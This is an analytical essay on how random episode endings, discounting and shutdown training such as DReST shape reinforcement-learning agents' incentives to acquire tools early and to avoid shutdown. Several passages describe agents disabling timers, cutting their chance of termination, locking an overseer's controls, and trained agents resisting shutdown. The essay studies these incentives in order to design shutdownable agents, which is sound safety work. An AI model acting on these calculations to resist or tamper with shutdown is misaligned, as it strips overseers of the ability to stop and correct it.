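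Thorstad disputes how much the theorems of Turner and colleagues establish. They concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but the argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity depends on agents pursuing power to a catastrophic degree. An agent could keep its options open without taking anything from anyone. Thorstad cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

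One of Thorstad's objections replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of all the agent's other futures, and the theorems then imply that most reward functions favour entering it at any discount rate. If that prediction were realistic, developers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. It seems more plausible that a capable agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good way to predict whether agents avoid shutdown. This weakens any estimate, including the 10/11, that depends on how finely someone has divided the alternatives to shutdown.

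In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad adds that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how it will behave. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less will shut down, even though it would do something else under most rearrangements of those numbers. Whether it could easily have ended up with different values depends on how it learned them, which the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't model. A developer deciding whether to add random endings therefore learns more from the rewards and setup times in their training environment than from the share of all possible reward functions that favour keeping options open.

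## Does an uncertain ending discourage acquisition more than a fixed limit?

The answer depends on how reward grows with time. If a tool raises earnings for as long as the episode lasts, an uncertain ending is less of a deterrent to making it than a fixed limit equal to the mean episode length. If the agent earns only a single reward for finishing a task, an uncertain ending can discourage preparation more.

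### A steady income

If an agent can either earn 1 point per step from the start or spend ten steps on setup and then earn 2 points per step, the better choice can depend on how episodes end. If every episode lasts exactly 16 steps, working from the start earns 16 points, while setting up first earns 12 because only six steps remain at the higher rate. If each step instead has a 6.25% chance of ending the episode, episodes still last 16 steps on average. Working from the start still earns 16 points on average, but setting up first now earns 16.8, which makes it the better policy even though 48% of episodes end before the agent earns anything.

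This happens because a short episode can reduce this policy's return only to zero, while a long one keeps adding to it. The agent earns nothing in the first ten steps and 2 points for every step after that. A graph of return against episode length is therefore flat up to step ten and then rises, which makes it convex. Suppose half of all episodes last two steps and half last 30. Setting up first returns 0 points in the short episodes and 40 in the long ones, for an average of 20, compared with 12 when every episode lasts 16 steps. Working at once still averages 16, because its return is proportional to length. Variation in length changes the average return from setting up first only if some episodes end before step ten. If half the episodes last 12 steps and half last 20, setting up first averages 12 points, the same as under the fixed limit.

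Jensen's inequality is the general rule behind this. It states that the average height of a convex curve over several points is at least its height at the average point. Spreading out the episode lengths around the same mean therefore never lowers the return from setting up first, and never changes the return from working at once. For geometric endings, the same conclusion follows from Bernoulli's inequality, (1 − h)^k ≥ 1 − kh. Dividing both sides by h gives

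γ^k/h ≥ 1/h − k

The left side is the average number of steps left after a setup of k steps when the ending is random, and the right side is the number left under a fixed limit of 1/h steps. In the example, these are 8.4 and 6. This comparison is a simple calculation about which policy is best, not a published finding about trained agents.

The size of the effect depends on how much the tool adds to the earning rate. The table gives the mean episode length above which a ten-step setup increases expected total reward, where a is the earning rate before the setup and b is the rate after it. In the uniform case, the software picks each episode's limit at random from 1 to some maximum, with every value equally likely, and does not reveal the limit to the agent.

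| Gain from setup | Fixed limit | Uniform limit, hidden | Geometric ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1.1a | 110 steps | 108 steps | 105 steps |
| b = 1.5a | 30 steps | 27.5 steps | 25 steps |
| b = 2a | 20 steps | 17 steps | 15 steps |
| b = 3a | 15 steps | 12 steps | 9.6 steps |
| b = 10a | 11 steps | 7.6 steps | 4.9 steps |

The kind of ending hardly matters when the setup brings a 10% improvement. When the improvement is tenfold, a fixed limit of ten steps rules out the setup, while a geometric ending with a mean of only five steps makes it worthwhile. Replacing a fixed limit with a random ending of the same mean length therefore most encourages the acquisitions with the largest payoff.

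Adding a random ending to an existing fixed limit also shortens the average episode. With a limit of 40 steps, setting up first returns 60 points and working at once returns 40. If the developer keeps that limit and adds a 10% chance of ending at each step, the average returns fall to 6.7 and 9.9, so working at once becomes better. The shorter average length causes this reversal. A fixed limit of ten steps, about the new average, would discourage setup even more, because setting up first would return nothing.

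All of this assumes that the agent spends time steps acquiring the tool. If it could get the tool instantly for 10 points, the return from an episode of T steps would be 2T − 10. Because this is linear in T, the expected return would depend only on the mean episode length. With a mean of 16 steps, it would be 22 under either a fixed limit or a random ending.

When acquisition takes time, the mean episode length can be misleading in another way. Suppose half of all episodes last four steps and half last 29. Setting up first returns 19 points on average, against 16.5 for working at once. If the short episodes last ten steps instead of four, the mean length and the return from working at once both rise from 16.5 to 19.5. Setting up first still returns only 19, so working at once is now better. The extra steps don't help an agent that sets up first, because it is still making its tool during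 them.

Economists have studied the same problem in education. Sheshinski (2009), in *Uncertain Longevity and Investment in Education*, showed that a rise in life expectancy is not enough to make people study for longer, although one common argument holds that they will because they have more years in which to earn back the cost. In that model, the best length of education increases with the working time a person can expect after finishing it, given that they live to finish it. If survival improves mainly at younger ages and the retirement age stays the same, life expectancy rises while this expected working time falls, and people should study less.

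### When more time stops paying

An outcome reward doesn't keep growing with the length of the episode. The agent in the earlier example gets one attempt at a task. It can try directly, which takes 12 steps and has a 60% chance of success, or prepare first, which takes 20 steps in total and has a 90% chance. A fixed limit of 20 steps leaves just enough time for the prepared route, which is clearly better. A 5% chance of ending at each step gives the same mean length but narrowly favours the direct route.

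The advantage of preparing depends on when the episode ends. If it ends before step 12 is complete, both routes fail and preparation makes no difference. If it ends after the direct route would have finished but before the prepared one does, the prepared agent loses the 60% chance of success it would have had on the direct route. In any longer episode, preparation raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points. This gain is the same in an episode of 200 steps as in one of 20, so long episodes can't make up for the short ones as they did for the agent with a steady income.

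Random endings don't always discourage preparation for an outcome reward more than fixed limits do. Preparation is worthwhile under a fixed limit if the whole prepared route fits, and under a geometric ending if the gain in success justifies the eight extra steps. If preparation raises the chance of success only from 80% to 90%, the random ending is the stronger deterrent, since a fixed limit rules preparation out only below 20 steps, while a geometric ending makes it a bad choice at any mean length below about 68 steps. But if the two routes take 200 and 208 steps and the chances are again 60% and 90%, a fixed limit of 205 steps makes preparation useless, while a geometric ending with a mean of 205 still favours it.

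The effect of a random ending therefore depends on whether extra time keeps adding to the agent's return, and even a steady income can run out. Suppose the agent that doubles its earnings after ten steps of setup is working in a quarry that holds only 24 units of stone. Under a fixed limit of 22 steps, it digs all 24 units if it sets up first and 22 if it starts work at once. If the episode length is instead geometric with the same mean, setting up first yields 11.8 units on average and working at once yields 14.8. Setting up loses its advantage because the quarry runs out in the long episodes that would otherwise have justified it.

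Biologists have studied a similar choice in annual plants, which can put energy into leaves and roots or into seeds. Larger leaves produce more energy later, but a plant that dies before making seeds leaves no offspring. In *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction of annual plants*, Amir and Cohen (1990) conclude that a plant that maximises its expected seed yield in an unpredictable environment should put everything into growth and then switch completely to seeds. If selection instead favours the highest expected logarithm of the yield, so that each extra seed matters less than the one before, the plant should grow and reproduce at the same time for a long period. This hedging lowers the average yield but also the risk of extinction.

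Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness*, studied the cases between these two. Their plants are safe for a fixed period and are then equally likely to die at any time in a second period. When fitness grows in proportion to seed mass or faster, the best plan switches at most once, from all growth to all seeds, but when fitness grows more slowly, it can be best to grow and make seeds at the same time. They also found that plants should mature earlier when individuals tend to die at the same time, as in a bad season, because a whole genetic type then shares the loss.

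Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected return, like the plant that maximises expected yield, so it does not hedge against random endings. A developer who wants hedging could make the reward grow more slowly than the total earned, for instance by rewarding the square root of the total stone dug.

### Telling the agent the limit

A random time limit has a different effect if the agent learns the length at the start of each episode. The agent then has no uncertainty about the ending to discount for, so it values rewards before the limit in full and ignores any after it, as it would under a fixed limit of that length.

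In the earlier example, a ten-step setup doubles earnings. If episode lengths are geometric and average 16 steps, an agent that doesn't know the length in advance should set up in every episode. An agent that knows it should set up only when the episode is longer than 20 steps, which is true of 27.5% of episodes. Knowing the length raises the average return from 16.8 points to 20.4, because the agent skips setup in episodes too short to make up for the time it takes.

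Announcing the limit thus cuts the share of episodes with early acquisition by almost three quarters. But the informed agent acquires the tool in the episodes where it can use it longest, so its average use falls by only 15%, from the uninformed agent's 8.4 steps per episode to 7.2. The announcement therefore looks like a much stronger deterrent if a developer counts acquisitions than if they measure how long the agent uses the tool.

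At a shorter mean length, announcing the limit has the opposite effect and encourages early acquisition. If episodes average 12 steps, an uninformed agent should never set up, because it has only a 42% chance of finishing the setup and needs at least 50%. An informed agent should set up in the 17.5% of episodes that last more than 20 steps.

Barro and Friedman (1977), in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, made the same comparison for people. In their model, a person can buy education in the first period of life to raise their income in every period. Someone who doesn't know how long they will live should buy the amount that suits the mean lifespan, because education in the model costs money but takes no time, so death can't interrupt it. Someone who learns their lifespan at birth can buy more education for a long life and less for a short one. Barro and Friedman use Jensen's inequality to show that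 expected lifetime wealth is higher when people know their lifespans. They add that a risk-averse person might still prefer not to know, because insurance can protect against an uncertain lifespan but can't help once everyone knows the date of death. This reason doesn't apply to an agent that maximises expected reward, because such an agent is not risk-averse about reward.

The value of knowing the length also affects how researchers judge a learner. In *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023) developed an algorithm for episodes whose length is drawn from a distribution and stays hidden while the episode runs. They measured its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for each episode's actual length. Because that benchmark uses information the learner lacks, the setup example has a gap of 20.4 − 16.8,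 or 3.6 points per episode, that learning cannot close.

Mandal and colleagues also state a lemma that regret against this benchmark never exceeds regret in an equivalent discounted problem. The lemma can't hold in general, because the best uninformed policy in the setup example has no regret in the discounted problem but falls 3.6 points short of the informed benchmark. The underlying identity between the two expected returns is sound.

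### Endings whose rate changes over time

That identity holds for any independent ending that the agent can't foresee, with the survival function S(t) as the weights. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on geometric weights, but they are only one case. The shape of S(t) determines whether an agent becomes more or less willing to invest as the episode goes on.

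Developers have also trained language models with a uniform limit, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to N. S(t) then falls in a straight line, S(t) = 1 − t/N, and the termination probability rises as fewer possible endings remain. With N = 31, that probability is 3.2% at the first step, 10% at the 22nd and 100% at the 31st. The mean episode length is 16 steps, and the ten-step setup that doubles earnings returns 14.9 points on average, compared with 16 for working immediately. The same setup returns 12 points under the fixed limit and 16.8 under the geometric ending.

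With a uniform limit, acquisition can stop being worthwhile as the episode goes on, much as it does in the final stretch before a fixed limit. With N = 40, the same setup is worth starting at the beginning of an episode but not once seven steps have passed. To act on this, the agent needs a counter or memory to tell it how many steps have passed. Otherwise it has to apply one rule to early and late steps alike.

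The opposite happens when each episode has a constant termination rate but the agent doesn't know what it is. Fedus and colleagues build on a result by Peter Sozou, who showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the rate leads to what psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. Sozou worked in continuous time with a hazard rate λ (lambda), for which the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt). A hazard rate of 0.05 corresponds to a 4.9% chance of ending per step. Now suppose that nature draws a new λ for every episode from an exponential distribution with mean m, in which low rates are the most common and very high ones are rare. Averaging the survival curves over all these rates gives

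S(t) = 1/(1 + mt)

With m = 0.05, half of all episodes last beyond 20 steps and one in six lasts beyond 100. If the rate were known to be 0.05, only 0.7% would last beyond 100 steps.

The curve has this long tail because dangerous episodes tend to end early. The episodes still running after 100 steps are mostly ones with a low rate, so the agent's survival is evidence that it is in a safe one. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives a formula for the case where λ follows a gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential. With shape α and rate β, the expected hazard after surviving t steps is α/(β + t). In Sozou's example α is 1 and β is 20, so the expected hazard falls from 5% at the start to 2.5% after 20 steps and 0.8% after 100.

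However, the exponential distribution makes the mean episode length infinite. Schultheis and colleagues prove that when α is 1 or less, the expected total of a steady positive reward is also infinite, and Mandal and colleagues exclude this kind of hyperbolic discounting from their analysis for that reason. Any real training environment would also need a maximum episode length. As that maximum grows, any lasting improvement eventually yields more reward than the agent gives up to make it, no matter how slow the setup or how small the gain.

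A gamma distribution with α = 2 and the same mean hazard of 5% avoids the problem and gives episodes an average length of about 40 steps. To be worth starting at the beginning of an episode, a ten-step setup has to multiply earnings by about 1.25, a 50-step setup by about 2.3 and a 100-step setup by about 3.5. With a known, constant rate and the same mean length, the figures are about 1.3, 3.5 and 12. A fixed limit of 40 steps would require a factor of 1.33 for the ten-step setup and rule out the other two. Uncertainty about the rate thus makes little difference to quick acquisitions but removes much of the deterrent against slow ones. A developer who varied the termination rate from episode to episode, perhaps to make training more robust, would weaken the discount on slow acquisitions, which a constant rate discounts most.

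An unknown ending rate would also change when the agent invests, because a setup that isn't worth starting at the beginning of an episode can become worth starting later. Under a constant or rising rate, this doesn't happen unless something else changes. Suppose a tool takes 50 steps to make and multiplies earnings by 1.5. In the gamma example, the agent should not start making it at the beginning of an episode. After about 60 steps, starting becomes better than never making the tool, but the best plan is to wait until about step 180. Only 3% of episodes last that long, so a developer who inspected a sample of ordinary episodes could easily miss this behaviour.

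A similar result holds for gathering information under fixed limits and geometric endings. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, studied a player who chooses repeatedly between a slot machine with known odds and one with unknown odds. For a broad class of weights on successive rewards, which covers both endings, once the known machine is the best choice, the player should stay with it. Trying the unknown machine is an investment in information, so the player should do it early or not at all.

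### Growing patience without changes of mind

Hyperbolic discounting is often associated with inconsistent choices. In an example from Fedus and colleagues, many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, yet would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. If they reapply the same discount curve each day, they will want to switch to the $1 million when day 365 arrives. An agent that reapplied its curve this way might plan to make a tool later and then keep putting it off.

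An agent that updates on its own survival doesn't have this problem. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) separates a person's pure preference for earlier rewards from the risk that a reward never arrives. If the pure preference is exponential, people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability stick to their original plan, however the risk changes over time. A falling risk makes them more patient about distant delays than about near ones, but if they survive to the later date, they face the lower risk they expected. The agent that waits until step 180 to make its tool is following a plan that was already best at step 1.

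After s steps, a consistent agent gives a reward t steps ahead the weight S(s + t)/S(s), the chance of surviving t more steps given that it has survived s. An inconsistent agent uses S(t), as if the episode had just begun. The two weights are always equal only when the ending is geometric, which is why the inconsistency never arises with an ordinary discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow an agent's discount function to change with its age and characterise the functions that keep its plans consistent.

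Idealised agents can also become more patient with age. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* considers replacing a constant discount factor with weights that fall as a power of the time step, k^(−α). The agent's effective planning horizon is then roughly proportional to its age. The paper describes this as appealing because people aged k seldom seem to plan more than about k years ahead.

### Experiments with uncertain lengths

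Fedus and colleagues tested hyperbolic discounting in a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent's only decision is which path to take. Path i takes i² steps and gives i points at the end. The agent trained without any hazard and discounted future rewards hyperbolically. The evaluation had no discounting, but each episode had a hidden hazard rate drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05.

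As with early acquisition, a longer wait brings a larger reward. If the hazard were known to be 0.05, the third path would be best, with nine steps and an expected value of 1.9 points. When the hazard is uncertain, the fourth and fifth paths, which take 16 and 25 steps, tie for best at 2.2 points. Uncertainty about the hazard therefore makes it worth waiting longer for a larger reward, as in the setup example.

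The hyperbolic agent estimated the true values of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with about 0.57 to 2.8 for agents with a single discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.975 still chose a best path, so its errors in valuing the other paths did not reduce its payoff in this task. Those errors would matter only if the best path were unavailable or the agent faced different choices.

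The advantage also shrank when the hyperbolic agent's assumptions were wrong. Its error rose to 0.49 when it assumed twice the true mean hazard, and to 0.81 when it assumed half. When the true hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, its error was 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.266 of the agent with γ = 0.975. These results support the mathematics only for agents trained with a discount and then exposed to a hazard. They don't show what an agent learns when random endings interrupt its training.

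Schultheis and colleagues also object that the method of Fedus and colleagues produces a policy that doesn't change with elapsed time, so the agent can't become more patient as it survives. In their own method, they make the value of each state depend on time as well, and use a neural network to solve the resulting equation.

Mandal and colleagues tested their algorithm in Taxi, a five-by-five grid where a driver must take a passenger to a destination. The driver loses 1 point per step and gains 20 for a delivery. They compared it with versions of an established algorithm that assumed a fixed length of 10, 20 or 30 steps, over 100 episodes of random length. With a geometric ending and a mean of 20 steps, the new algorithm had lower regret than all of them. Even the versions that assumed the correct mean did worse, because a learner that plans for exactly 20 steps gives full weight to a reward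 at step 19 and ignores one at step 21. For lengths with a heavier tail, where a few episodes are extremely long, the new algorithm only matched the best of the fixed-length versions.

The learner doesn't need to know the distribution of episode lengths in advance, because it can learn the distribution during training even when each episode's limit is hidden. Every completed episode reveals one length, and Mandal and colleagues show that an algorithm can estimate the survival curve from these lengths. For geometric endings, not knowing the distribution changes their regret bound by at most logarithmic factors.

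Fedus and colleagues also tried hyperbolic discounting on Atari video games. Their agent improved on Rainbow, a strong existing agent, in 14 of 19 games. To find out why, they built another version that also learned values for many discount factors at once, but chose its actions using ordinary exponential discounting. It performed about as well, so the improvement apparently came from learning about several time horizons together rather than from acting on the hyperbolic values.

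## What if the agent can influence when the episode ends?

A random ending stops being equivalent to a discount factor once the agent can change the probability of ending, because making the episode last longer then becomes a form of early acquisition. An agent that earns b points per step and has a chance h of ending at each step has an expected return of b/h. Doubling b and halving h both double this return, so a way of staying in operation, which reduces h, can be worth as much as a better tool, which increases b.

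Suppose an episode has a 5% chance of ending at each step, and the agent can cut this to 1% by taking a precaution, such as disabling a timer, that requires k steps without reward. The 5% rate applies until the precaution is finished, so the agent finishes it in a fraction 0.95^k of episodes. It then has 100 more steps on average instead of 20. The precaution increases expected total reward if 0.95^k is greater than 0.01/0.05, or one fifth. It can therefore take up to 31 steps, which is longer than the mean episode of 20 steps without it. A tool that doubles the reward per step is worth acquiring only if that takes at most 13 steps without reward.

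With an explicit discount factor of 0.95, the agent can spend the same 13 steps on the tool, but it has no reason to take the precaution because no random event can end the episode. The table lists the longest setup without reward that still raises the expected return, including for a random ending combined with a mild discount.

| What the setup achieves | 5% ending, no discount | 5% ending, γ = 0.99 | No random ending, γ = 0.95 |
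|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the reward per step | 13 steps | 11 steps | 13 steps |
| Cuts the chance of ending to 2.5% | 13 steps | 8 steps | no benefit |
| Cuts it to 1% | 31 steps | 17 steps | no benefit |
| Cuts it to 0.1% | 76 steps | 27 steps | no benefit |
| Removes it | no limit | 29 steps | no benefit |

If nothing else limits the episode, an undiscounted agent should be willing to spend any number of steps removing the random ending, because its expected return afterwards is infinite. With a maximum of 200 steps per episode, removing it would be worth at most 40 steps without reward. A developer who replaces an explicit discount with random endings therefore loses one limit on how much the agent can gain by staying in operation.

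Staying in operation longer also makes other acquisitions worthwhile. Suppose a tool takes 15 steps to make and raises the agent's reward from 1 point per step to 2. If the episode has a 5% chance of ending at each step, the agent does better without the tool, earning 20 points on average instead of 18.5. But if it first spends ten steps cutting that chance to 1% and then makes the tool, its average return rises to 103. Making the tool before taking the precaution returns only 55. An agent that can influence when the episode ends can therefore have reason to lower the chance of ending first, then acquire the tools that random endings were meant to discourage.

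An outcome reward limits this incentive, because the agent needs the episode to last only until it completes the task. With a 5% chance of ending per step, the agent with the 20-step task completed it in 32% of episodes. Spending four steps to cut the chance to 1% raises the completion rate to 60%. But even a precaution that removes the random ending completely has to take fewer than 20 steps, because a longer one would expose the agent to the original risk for at least as long as doing the task would.

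A random ending cuts off the agent's future reward. This discourages slow acquisitions, but it also gives the agent an incentive to delay the ending. The simplest remedy is to prevent the agent from influencing when the episode ends, for example by sampling and enforcing the time limit in software that the agent can't access.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

If the ending is independent of the agent's actions, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank, because every policy collects it for the same number of steps on average. When the agent can affect the ending, policies that keep the episode running longer collect the constant more often. In the earlier example, the miner's expected return is 15 points in a tunnel that may collapse and 50 in the open, where episodes last five times as long on average. If the developer subtracts 1 point per step, these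 returns become 5 and 0, so the tunnel becomes the better choice. The same happens with any penalty above 0.875 points per step. Developers sometimes use such penalties to make an agent hurry, as in the Taxi task, where the driver loses a point per step.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this result. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, and some related agents. In their models, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the chance of death. They proved that, for a reward-maximising agent, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. If all other rewards are positive, zero is the worst possible outcome, so an agent that knows its environment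 avoids certain death. If they are all negative, zero is the best outcome, so the agent chooses certain death whenever it can. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore reverses the agent's behaviour, although the differences between rewards stay the same.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, because an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

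They also found that AIXI assigns a rising probability to its own survival, whatever the true risk, because it learns within a single life and never observes its own death. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem during training, since the learner sees many episodes end.

### Endings that depend on behaviour

Some researchers use controllable endings to keep an agent within limits. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the agent's chance of continuing falls whenever it breaks a limit, such as putting too much force on a joint. The paper proves that adding a constant κ (kappa) to every reward changes the total reward, scaled to an average per step, by exactly κ times the probability of surviving to a randomly chosen step. In its experiments on simulated walking, the reward was 1 minus the effort used, and the constant 1 gave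 the agent an incentive to stay within its limits.

On a model with 90 muscles, this method reached its closest match to human walking after 21 million training steps, while an established method took 90 million. At their best, the two matched human movement for 63% and 65% of the walking cycle. But lowering the chance that an episode continues discourages an action and can't rule it out. In a simulated car task, one variant of the method either exceeded the safety limit or lost most of its reward.

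In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues used endings to teach an agent what people dislike. They modelled an observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, who can stop the agent. Each action has a hidden cost, which represents how much it annoys the observer, and the chance of being stopped rises with the accumulated cost along an S-shaped curve. If all the costs are zero, this chance is constant and has the same effect as an ordinary discount factor. The agent estimates the costs by comparing when the observer stopped it with when the observer didn't. It then discounts future rewards by its estimated chance of not being stopped, which depends on its behaviour.

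They tested this in a driving game where the simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins. Their agent scored 8.7 on average, compared with 5.3 for a standard learner and 5.9 for one that lost points each time the passenger stopped it. When they replaced the passenger with a model of five human supervisors, built from 512 of their stops, their agent scored 8.3, the standard learner 4.9 and the penalised learner 7.4. Without the changing discount factor, their agent's score fell to 6.9 with the original passenger and 5.9 with the model.

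Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and earning reward are compatible, since an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. In their game, the only way to survive was to drive as the passenger liked. An agent that could also lock the passenger's controls or mislead the passenger would have the same reason to do so.

An agent's resources can also determine when it has to stop. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose budget rises and falls with their rewards and who must stop when it reaches zero. In one example, an assistant's budget represents a user's patience and stands at 10 points. A moderate answer gains 10 points 90% of the time and loses 20 otherwise, for an average gain of 7. An ambitious answer gains 10 points 95% of the time and loses 100 otherwise, for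 an average gain of 4.5. In the last round, the assistant can't lose more than the 10 points it has, so its own average gain is 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the ambitious one. It therefore gives the ambitious answer, even though the user may bear the full loss.

The assistant can also ask a vague question, which gains only 1 point but carries no risk. If a thousand rounds remained, it would do better to start with these questions until it had enough budget to survive a bad result. Much like early acquisition, they would earn almost nothing and be worthwhile only because they protect future rounds.

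### Making interruptions cost nothing

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed another approach, called safe interruptibility. The agent can still affect an interruption, but the interruption is kept from influencing what the agent learns. An operator sometimes overrides the agent's actions, and the agent uses a learning algorithm that these overrides don't bias. Q-learning is one such algorithm because it values an action according to the best action available next, even if the operator then makes the agent do something else.

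Jan Leike and colleagues tested safe interruptibility in a small gridworld in 2017. According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024), an agent trained with Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C learned to resist it. A2C is a policy gradient method, which directly raises the probability of actions that tend to be followed by more reward. Safe interruptibility doesn't work with such methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. Thornley and colleagues add that safe interruptibility only ensures that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown, so the agent might still resist in a new situation.

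Safe interruptibility would also stop random endings from discouraging early acquisition. A safely interruptible learner ignores the reward it loses to interruptions, so it has no reason to prevent them, but it also doesn't discount a slow acquisition for the chance that the episode ends early.

### Training agents to be neutral about length

Thornley and colleagues propose an alternative that does work with policy gradient methods. They train agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens in a run up to shutdown. The agent should reliably pick the better of two trajectories of the same length, but choose at random between trajectories of different lengths. They treat random choice as a lack of preference. They don't want the agent to prefer short runs, because it might then misbehave on purpose to get itself shut down.

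Their reward function, DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), pays less for a length that the agent has already chosen often. The agent repeats the same task many times in a series. In the i-th repetition, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length in this series, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at the current length. Here λ is not a hazard rate but a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run four times in a row gets 0.81 of the normal reward for a fifth long run and 1.23 times the normal reward for a short one. It can't tell one repetition from another, so it can't simply alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much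 as possible at whichever length it chooses.

They measure the agent's neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of episode length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the average fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

In the main gridworld, a run ended after four steps unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The best coin to collect was worth 2 points in a short run and 3 in a long one. Agents trained with an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time, with a neutrality of 0.20 and a usefulness of 0.94. DReST agents pressed it about half the time, with a neutrality of 0.99 and a usefulness of 0.90, and they learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

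The ordinary agents pressed the button even though they trained with a discount factor of 0.95. Even on the eighth and last step, the 3-point coin would have a discounted value of about 2.1, more than the full value of the 2-point coin. An explicit discount doesn't create an incentive to delay the ending, but it can't be relied on to remove an existing one.

A developer may not know how much an agent could earn at each length, and so may not know m. Thornley and colleagues therefore ran another test without dividing by m. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as one length's coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other's.

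Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks, including four language models, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They corrected the paper in October 2026 after finding that the order of the answer options had partly caused their original language-model results. In new gridworlds, ordinary agents had a neutrality of 0 and DReST agents about 0.75. DReST agents were also 11% to 17% more useful there, although ordinary agents had done better in the gridworlds used for training.

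The language models read about a task, then chose when to shut down and whether to deliver better or worse work. On new tasks, their neutrality was 0.65 to 0.88 after DReST training and 0.06 or less after ordinary fine-tuning. The DReST-trained models still almost always chose the better work for the length they picked.

In a more demanding test, the models could change the odds of shutdown by giving up some of their score. In one example, shutdown had a 65% chance of coming early, and a legal summary would score 3 points if it did and 9 if it came late. Writing a script to manage the running time would cut the chance of early shutdown to 25% but take 2 points off the score in either case. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises its expected score would write it and a neutral one would not. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DReST reduced the share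 of answers that gave up points to change the odds by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 when the expected gain was small. The training examples had involved no uncertainty about shutdown, so this is some evidence that neutrality carries over to a new kind of choice. But the models were answering multiple-choice questions, and it is much easier to train those answers than to train how an agent acts in a long task.

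Thornley and colleagues expect advanced agents to show the same pattern, because giving something up to change the odds would be self-defeating. They compare it to freely choosing to settle a decision with a coin toss and then paying to bias the coin. Their full argument needs further assumptions about how advanced agents choose, and they describe it as somewhat speculative.

### Neutrality or impatience?

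A shutdown timer can make an agent impatient by making it prefer to shut down after a set time. Thornley and colleagues object that there may be no duration that is both long enough for the agent to be capable and short enough to be safe. Frequent random endings have a similar drawback because they discourage useful preparation as well as harmful preparation. A neutral agent can still carry out a long plan as well as a run of a given length allows.

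However, neutrality doesn't determine whether an agent will acquire tools early. It rules out an option only if another is at least as good at every possible episode length and better at one or more. When the miner doesn't know how long the episode will last, digging at once is better in short episodes and making the pickaxe is better in long ones, so neutrality rules out neither. Developers could perhaps combine the two methods, using random endings that the agent can't influence to discourage slow acquisitions and DReST to make the agent neutral about endings it can influence. The DReST experiments didn't test this combination, because chance played no part in the episode lengths of their training tasks.

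Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that neutrality reduces performance too much. In one example, a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more, which lets the agent collect both available coins. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, and would do the same however many coins the longer run offered. The usefulness measure doesn't count this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the length it chose. Thorstad likens this to reasoning that you're better off not paying your taxes whether or not you go to jail, which ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

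This objection is strongest when the agent has to judge whether a job needs more time. It is weaker when an operator sets the length, because a neutral agent still makes good use of whatever time it has.

### Would agents resist being stopped?

Thorstad also doubts that the case for worrying about shutdown is strong enough to justify the drawbacks. Thorstad thinks the relevant danger is an agent that refuses to stop when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Survival helps with many goals, but an agent may have several goals at once, and a catastrophe would set many of them back. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that continuing would do harm. Thorstad compares an agent that heeds such a request to a dog that drops something when told to, even though it would rather keep it.

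The same objection applies to the b/h calculation, which assumes that the agent's reward doesn't depend on whether it obeys. A ten-step precaution that cuts the chance of ending from 5% to 1% raises the expected return from 20 points to 60. A 40-point penalty for tampering would cancel that gain if the developer caught every attempt, but the penalty would have to be 400 points if only one attempt in ten were caught.

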